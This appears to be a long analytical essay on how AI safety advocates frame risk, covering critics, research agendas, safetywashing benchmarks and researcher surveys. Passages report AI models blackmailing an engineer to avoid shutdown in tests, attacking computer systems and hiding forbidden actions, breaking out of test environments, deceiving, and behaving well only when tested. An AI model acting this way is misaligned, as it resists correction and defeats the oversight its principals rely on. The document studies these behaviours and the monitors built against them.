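Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the theory in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with past progress, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. In a separate note, he doubted that such a break was close, but said that regulating a fully automated loop of self-improvement would be better than limiting computing power. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore partly about whether that loop is near.

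If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than AI takeover. They also refuse to weigh takeover by its probability, because there are no comparable past events or precise models on which to base estimates, and the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on a danger they cannot measure. Williams (2026), discussing responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing people who expect superintelligence soon, since many are well informed and the consequences would be immense if they were right.

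### Objections to the field's purpose

Other critics care less about the odds of catastrophe than about whose interests the warnings serve. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and three co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter with a statement that AI's harms were real, already present and caused by the choices of people and companies. They asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Sinha (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails policy. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

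In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres attacks the aims of AI safety itself. Torres traces the field to what Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL, an acronym for overlapping movements including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The argument starts with Bostrom, who in 2002 used "existential risk" for anything that would prevent a vast future of digital posthumans. On that definition, never building superintelligence would also be an existential catastrophe. Torres argues that "aligned" AI then means AI that delivers this future, in which ordinary humans may have no place. Torres contrasts this view with that of the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 proposed banning whole fields of dangerous technology.

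Torres limits the charge to the field "as traditionally conceived", and it applies less well to some current arguments and work. Neel Nanda argues from the possible deaths of people alive today, and Yudkowsky's own institute now campaigns for a worldwide halt. A deception detector is also useful to someone who wants no posthuman future. But Torres's objection is still a problem for advocates who chose a milder message because it worked better. A critic who already suspects a hidden purpose is unlikely to trust them more after learning why they chose it.

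### The shared arguments and their limits

Researchers who study existing systems can test their ideas directly, for example by running a proposed fix for reward hacking to see whether it works. Samuel Bowman says in his Future of Life Institute profile that today's failures are especially worth studying because future systems may share building blocks with current ones. But some failures may appear only in more capable systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which developers must prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities behind them.

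In a 2022 appeal, Bowman gives the example of developers training a model to be truthful. A model that knows little about its situation may learn to try to tell the truth, while one that understands its situation may learn to say whatever its developers believe. Both would look honest in training, so success with the first would give developers false confidence in the second. The dilemma has eased a little because leading models already show some deception, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and researchers can now study it directly.

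Experiments on current models also produce papers, which students need for academic careers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers instead built their own system of training, funding and self-publishing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says in it that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing." Publication also favours whatever is easy to measure. A benchmark only approximates the real goal, so researchers can raise their scores without reducing the danger, especially where scores mostly track general capability.

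A near-term framing can bring in people who reject the forecast of catastrophe. Only about 3% of surveyed AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, and in *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to treating concern about it as a necessary part of safety work. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found that the two camps largely agreed on near-term policy priorities despite their opposed forecasts.

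The agreement breaks down when one side considers the other's remedy dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading powerful AI widely, partly through downloadable models, and admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. People who fear a takeover may prefer to limit powerful AI to a few closely watched developers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defence. In May 2026 they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments need a stronger justification for restricting companies over harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. But they support more funding for research on AI risks whichever forecast is right. A coalition of this kind could therefore win research funding much more easily than a halt to AI development.

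Advocates who warn about present harms, such as chatbots misleading patients, also have less to lose from a failed forecast because their warnings have no deadline. If the next three years pass without an AI takeover, that won't refute Christiano's 15% estimate, but many people will remember the estimate as a false alarm.

Claims about what AI can't do also go out of date. In 2022, Bowman complained that serious researchers still said language models couldn't handle negation, which he thought ten minutes with a current model would disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. A critic's reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), lists this among the predictions that have failed or soon will.

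For an instrumental advocate, the worst outcome is that developers fix the documented harms but not the one the advocate fears. Suppose a company buys the deception detector because its chatbot misleads patients. Better medical data removes nearly all the errors, and the company cancels the detector. Patients are safer, and a sincere advocate can turn to the next harm. But the model may still be able to hide an aim from its supervisors, and the company has lost its only stated reason to check. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research could drift in this way when the people doing it didn't share its original motive. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who worry about existential risk to keep checking that the work remained relevant to it. That requires some people in the field to keep discussing the risk openly.

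## Whether one research agenda can serve both aims

Advocates who want to join the existential and near-term framings believe that much alignment research can serve both aims. For example, a tool that detects deception could stop a chatbot from misleading patients now and later expose a far more capable system that hides its aims. People who disagree about extinction could fund such a tool together. If much alignment research has this dual use, the framing an advocate leads with matters less, because people who join for either reason will help with both problems. Otherwise, a near-term pitch could fill the field with researchers who never work on the existential risk their recruiters were worried about.

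### Proposals for a common cause

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reconciling "presentists", who wanted attention for existing AI, with "futurists", who wanted it for the radically transformative AI that might follow. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for its effects on society, with both kinds in each camp. On this view, a futurist who fears superintelligence has more in common with a critic of racially biased sentencing software than with a fellow futurist who wants to build a thinking machine for its intellectual interest.

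Baum listed three things that the socially minded members of both camps could do together: persuade AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, study how to make any AI system more beneficial, and seek policies that improve the effects of all AI. He expected that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. He based this on reading about the two camps and talking to their members, five years before the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction.

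He also noticed that both camps can reason from equality. A presentist objects to biased sentencing because everyone's life should count the same. A futurist extends the principle to people not yet born, who could vastly outnumber the living. The futurist concludes that biased sentencing matters less than AI that could end civilisation or change its course, so the two could still disagree about which problem to fund.

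*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that the near-term and long-term camps could each benefit from paying attention to the other. People who work on immediate problems could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could also affect long-term outcomes. For example, a law that lets inspectors examine hiring software might later give them the access they need to examine a model for hidden aims.

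Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same practical decision for different reasons. Two legislators might both vote to make AI companies report accidents, one because faulty products hurt consumers and the other because the reports could give early warning of a loss of control. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Stix and Maas added that the real disagreements don't divide neatly into a near-term and a long-term camp, much as Prunkl and Whittlestone had argued. But an incompletely theorized agreement covers only the decision. If the agency that receives the reports can investigate only one accident in ten, the two legislators will want it to choose different ones.

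In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that smaller present harms, which people usually call ethical or social, could also lead to an existential catastrophe by accumulating until they pass a critical threshold. Writers on the subject usually imagine a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and the philosopher Toby Ord makes such an event part of the definition of existential catastrophe.

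If Kasirzadeh is right, some people who work on social harms are already reducing existential risk. To rely on this argument, an advocate would have to show that the harms compound and that societies could not reverse them. The argument also gives no reason to think that work on social harms will prevent a sudden takeover. It adds a second existential danger alongside takeover, and the two may need quite different research.

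### What counts as safety research

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to find out what safety researchers work on. They thought that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who reject forecasts of existential risk.

The reviewers searched two large indexes of academic papers for work that combined terms for AI or machine learning, words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. The search, completed on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI and whose results applied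 beyond one narrow use.

They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when training data is mislabelled. Then came poor monitoring of AI systems, badly specified systems, weak control over what agents do, unsafe exploration by learning agents, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", covered agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

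Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's choice of sources and search terms helped to produce this ranking. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics, so the search picked up many papers on ordinary classifiers. They acknowledged that the indexes mostly omit preprints, company research and online forums, where people worried about extinction publish much of their work. Their review is good evidence that researchers can do safety work without mentioning extinction, but weak evidence that this work would help against a system that resists control. We learn little about a model that conceals its plans by studying a classifier that copes with blurred photographs, although better monitoring could help with both problems.

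### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. The two groups would probably do so more often if they shared one agenda. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, only 609 matched keywords from both lists.

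Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They calculated that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. But about half of these people had used keywords from both lists, so the camps may overlap more in what they study than in whom they work with.

They also reported that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and took this as a sign that contact depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors and would exist without any rift.

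A better measure is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which suggests a gap between safety and ethics. However, they connected only 15.0% of pairs in which both authors worked on ethics, so ethics researchers were at least as far from one another as from safety researchers.

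The labels are a larger problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared them with its own, narrower classification of 4,317 of the same papers. The two classifications mostly agreed on which papers were about ethics, but only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled "safety" met the narrower definition. Another 31% dealt with reliability, including robustness and verification, and 32% were general machine learning, some of it using safety terms in another sense. So Roytburg and Miller mainly measured how separate ethics researchers are from specialists in model reliability. It remains unclear how often people worried about losing control of AI collaborate with either group.

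Researchers who never meet can still use the same tools. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for instance, that ethics researchers could use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to audit systems for bias. But an advocate who recruits people through present harms may hope that colleagues will later interest them in loss of control, and few colleagues will be able to do that if ethics and safety researchers rarely work together.

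### When better models look like safer ones

Work labeled as safety research may turn out to be ordinary AI development. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether the scores used to measure safety were really measuring general ability. If they were, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

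They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they treated each model's value on it as its general capability. For each safety test, they then ranked the models by capability and by their score on that test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

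| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
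| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first five safety tests in the table therefore added little to what the ability tests already measured. On the last two safety tests, more capable models did worse.

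A rising TruthfulQA score could satisfy someone who cares only about present harms, because patients who use larger models benefit if those models tell fewer falsehoods. A philanthropist has less reason to fund work on improving the score, because developers would probably have improved it anyway.

The useful tests covered both near-term and existential concerns. Discrim-Eval measures discrimination, a present harm, and MACHIAVELLI measures power-seeking, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. Ren and colleagues observed that this research was especially popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, yet people increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for improving models' performance at mathematics.

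The history of scalable oversight suggests that researchers who share the field's original motive, fear of extinction, may still drift into work that developers would have done for profit. Hendrycks and Woodside had seen that motive as a safeguard against drift.

A test can still be useful despite a high correlation. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence matches that accuracy. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But a researcher comparing training methods on one model may still learn from it which method makes the model's confidence more realistic.

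*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later used this kind of comparison. AI agents tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, by further training a fixed model. They had to improve its safety scores while largely preserving its general ability, so they could not succeed just by making it more capable. The paper measured deception with MASK, a 2025 test by Ren and others that separates a model's honesty from its accuracy.

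### Whether a narrow fix carries over

The best methods in that experiment also worked on tests that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose misconduct, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This gives some reason to hope that fixing current faults will also help with future ones. Anthropic cautioned that such tests only approximate real-world misconduct and that the researchers had not checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

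*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why the way a developer fixes a fault matters. Earlier tests had put AI models in invented situations where they could protect themselves or their goals by misbehaving. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In three such tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the AI explained its ethical reasoning reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1%.

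The researchers then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on test-like situations had not reduced misconduct on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

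Kutasov and colleagues called the narrow method risky because it made misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A company that wants to reassure customers could easily stop there, with a model that scores very well on the test but is still unreliable. The broader method also needed much less training data, so even a company that cared only about the score had reason to prefer it, though this may not be true for other faults.

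They also warned that they had mostly studied small and medium-sized models and that their tests could miss some kinds of misconduct. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some broad improvements clearly occur, but developers cannot yet count on them.

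Lindsey mainly described a change in his own team's work that has brought the two aims closer together. After years of trying to explain neural networks completely, the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody has to find out what the models were "thinking" at the time. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes reading what they write less useful. The team is therefore building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, much as the deception detector would.

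A year earlier, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems that had to be solved for human-level AI to go well, and they wanted to measure progress by experiment. In 2022, Nanda had advised effective altruists to open with the risk of extinction, so his turn to practical problems did not come from thinking the danger trivial.

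Both changes make a stronger case for a shared agenda than the older bridging proposals could, because today's models do some of the things people feared from future ones. The drawback is that fewer people are now looking for a complete account of how a model works, which controlling a superintelligence might require. Lindsey does not consider the new monitors reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

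In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. The break-ins of 2026 have since made current models look worse.

The two aims overlap substantially in research on deception and on catching models that evade supervision, but only slightly in much of the work called "robustness". Nobody has shown that success in addressing today's faults will carry over to systems that can recognise when they are being tested and behave well only then.

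### How much drift a near-term pitch can afford

A simple calculation can show what this means for recruitment. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose 1,000 students hear an existential pitch, 2% of them join the field, and 80% of those who join work on the target problem, which is keeping control of highly capable AI. The pitch has produced 16 researchers on that problem:

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16

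Suppose 10% of another 1,000 students join after a near-term pitch. This pitch does as well as the first if 16% of those 100 recruits work on the target problem. The share can be five times smaller because the pitch attracts five times as many people.

This assumes that other work is worth nothing and that both pitches attract equally good researchers. To relax the first assumption, let *v* be the value of a year's work on something else, compared with a year on the target problem. To relax the second, let *q* be the average quality of the existential recruits, compared with the near-term ones. If a share *s* of the near-term recruits work on the target problem, the two pitches are worth:

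- Existential: *q* × (16 + 4*v*)
- Near-term: 100 × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*]

Setting these equal gives the break-even share:

*s* = [*q* × (0.16 + 0.04*v*) − *v*] / (1 − *v*)

| Value of other work (*v*) | Relative quality of existential recruits (*q*) | Break-even share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 7% |
| 1/6 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 1 | 23% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 2 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 25% |
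| 0 | 6.25 | 100% |

The result depends heavily on *v*, the value of other work relative to work on the target problem. If *v* is at least a sixth, the near-term pitch breaks even when none of its recruits work on the target problem. But *v* can also be negative, since recruits who set out to improve oversight and end up making models better at mathematics may bring the danger closer. In that case, nearly a quarter of the recruits must stay on the target problem for the near-term pitch to break even.

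Either pitch could attract better researchers. People who accept the existential argument may work harder on the target problem and choose better projects, which would make *q* larger than 1. If Hendrycks and Woodside are right that many of the best researchers follow their interests and respond little to warnings, *q* would be smaller. A few exceptional people may also account for much of what a field achieves, so the average quality of 20 recruits could depend on whether one particular person joined.

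Recruits may also drift away from the target problem over time. Suppose that 95% of the existential recruits working on it stay with it each year, but only 80% of the near-term recruits do, perhaps because chatbots improve and they lose interest. With *v* at 0 and *q* at 1, about 22% of the near-term recruits must now start on the problem for them to supply as much work over five years as the existential recruits.

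People can also move to the target problem over time. Someone who came to stop chatbots from misleading patients might do so after discovering that a model's answers can conceal information it has learned. Suppose nobody leaves either group, and the near-term group starts with 10 people on the target problem. If three more of its members switch to that problem each year, the group averages 16 people on it over the five years.

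Advocates have some control over the share of recruits whose work serves both aims, because they choose which near-term problem to present. Students who join to build a deception detector for medical AI work on detecting models' hidden aims from the start, even if they think only of patients. Students who answer a call for "reliable AI" could end up almost anywhere in the field. If they were distributed across it like the papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group would be making models cope with noisy data.

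## How AI researchers rank the risks in surveys

Advocates choosing a message for machine-learning researchers want to know how many already take each framing seriously. Two large surveys from 2024 asked different questions, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. In one, over half of the researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

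### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the latest results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions stayed the same between 2016 and 2023, which makes the series a useful record of how opinion has changed.

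In the best-known question, researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." In 2023, 1,321 people answered this version of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very high estimates.

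AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents to one of two variants. The median was also 5% for the variant limited to the next hundred years, but 10% for the one about extinction through people's inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each variant, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a small change in wording doubled the median.

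Every respondent was also asked about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median probability was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad".

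| Year | Researchers who answered | Results on the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2022 | 738 | 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance; 41–51% did so for extinction or disempowerment, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Over half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance |

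These figures show no steady rise in fear. The 2023 figures come from the survey paper as quoted by IFLScience. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts had extended its invitations from two publication venues to six, so the fall may only mean that different people answered. The 2024 result, which Alexander cites, implies a median of at least 10%. That is at least double the 2023 median for the general wording, but the median for the wording about control was already 10%, so the real change may be small.

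Support for safety research has grown among AI researchers. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted the field to give it higher priority. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68%. AI Impacts found about 70% in 2023, as DailyAI reported, and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase therefore came before the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023.

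The 2021 survey described safety research in near-term language, as work to make AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. AI Impacts uses the term for research that aims to minimise the potential risks of AI. Someone who wants fairer hiring software and someone who fears an AI takeover could both want more of this research, so advocates of either framing can't count the whole 72% as supporters.

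### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers name their own worries. The team, from University College London, collected 43,325 AI papers by 165,226 authors, posted to a public archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses.

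One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing an answer in up to three if it mentioned several worries. No category accounted for much more than a tenth of the answers.

| Category | Share of answers | A typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or armies use AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | People use AI wrongly or for unsuitable tasks |
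| Misinformation | 8.8% | Fake videos influence how people vote |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replaces office workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | People expect far too much of AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | AI learns discrimination from old data |
| Performance | 4.0% | AI confidently gives false information |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI that may not share our interests makes important decisions |
| Black box | 3.8% | Nobody understands how a model reaches its answers |
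| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over or wipes out humanity |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. But their categories split concern about very powerful AI into several small groups, including advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these three to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12.0%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could have several labels and some people who mentioned advanced AI sounded more curious than afraid.

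An advocate who reads the 3% figure and decides to talk about product reliability instead may reach no more people. Worries about performance and black-box models make up at most 7.8% of answers, close to the 7.4% for existential risk plus alignment and control. The most common worries are about what people will do with AI, and alignment research has little to offer someone who fears that employers will use a perfectly reliable model to replace their staff.

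Researchers' worries also depended on whether they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. About half the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (5% against 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Anyone warning the doubters about losing control of AGI must therefore first persuade them that it will be built.

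### How both results can be true

A researcher who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance may still worry most about criminals using AI for fraud on a huge scale, because she is almost certain that will happen. She would be among the half of respondents in the AI Impacts survey who give extinction at least a 10% chance and, if she wants safety research to have higher priority, among the 72% who share that view. But the UCL team asks for one greatest worry, so its results would include her answer under "malicious use" and omit her 10% estimate. If every researcher answered as she does, all would give extinction at least a 10% chance and none would name it as their greatest worry.

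The two surveys also prompted people differently. AI Impacts described extinction and asked for a number, which may have led people to consider a scenario they would otherwise have ignored. UCL's respondents had to think of a worry themselves, and may have chosen whatever was in the news or had recently gone wrong at work. The UCL team, which was not looking for a forecast, explained in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk.

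AI Impacts' data support this explanation, because the sample that produced the extinction estimates was also very concerned about more familiar harms. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. At least a third of participants chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for each scenario, and more than half did for six of them, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality.

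A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so we might expect anyone who believes that estimate to rank extinction first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the survey answers looked contradictory, because anyone who saw a 10% chance of extinction ought to be extremely concerned.

People may not worry in proportion to expected deaths, and may think more about harms that are close at hand or that their own work could cause. In that case, many researchers already accept the main premise of an existential pitch and lack only a reason to act on it. Alternatively, they may have made up a number on the spot that they would not defend. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, discusses the possibility that some people who answer 5% really mean something like 0.01%. That would reduce the expected deaths by a factor of 500, and anyone making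 an existential pitch would have to argue for its main premise almost from scratch. These surveys can't show which explanation is right.

### Hope and fear together

Most researchers who see serious risks in AI also expect benefits from it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

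O'Donovan and colleagues describe three other surveys with similar results. Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group (40.9%) thought both were high, a view only 21.2% of the public shared. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

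The third survey covered 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of these, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many of them would have considered it premature to warn about losing control of AI within three years.

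An advocate can therefore warn most researchers about AI's risks without asking them to give up their hopes for it. A pitch that treated AI as mostly harmful would have matched few researchers' views in 2024, when only 9% of UCL's respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

### Who answered and who asked

All these percentages describe people who chose to respond. In 2023, that was 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted. Suppose half of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance. They would make up 7.5% of everyone contacted:

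0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075

The true share would be 7.5% if no nonrespondents held this view and 92.5% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires knowing something about the people who didn't answer.

A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not opened the survey. Grace has several replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

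That last result is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from a minority of worried enthusiasts. People who consider all such forecasting silly could still have stayed away, but Grace thinks there were few of them, partly because a tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have had reasons of that kind. Women were also less likely to respond, and gave less extreme answers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond too, but gave higher estimates of the risk.

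A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' question before the talks began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. An advocate who judges researchers' opinions by the people at such events will greatly overestimate how many researchers already agree.

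The UCL survey had a lower response rate than the AI Impacts survey. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those it invited. It did not pay respondents, and it accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. It also invited a wider range of people than AI Impacts did, including scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study AI. If these people think less about advanced AI, including them would lower the share of respondents who name existential risk.

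Each team's results fit its views on the subject. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that AI Impacts had links to effective altruism and that its survey's wording encouraged people to see AI as a threat to human existence without specifying how AI would cause extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. But they also wrote that AI safety had put speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones, and urged policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

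The criticism of probability questions is partly justified. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different wordings can produce substantially different forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date for the same 50% chance was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

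Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The surveys are strong enough for that, even if we can't say whether the typical researcher would put the risk at 2% or 10%.

### Opinion since 2024

Both surveys took place in 2024, before AI models broke out of their test environments and before leading researchers backed Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction in September 2026 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Researchers can change their minds quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. But the median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed at about 5%, so expecting advanced AI sooner doesn't necessarily make people more afraid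 of it.

Paul Christiano's warning depends on the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself, which many researchers once doubted. When AI Impacts asked about this "intelligence explosion" argument in 2016, half of the respondents gave it no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct. The argument may be easier to make now that AI companies are openly trying to automate their own research.

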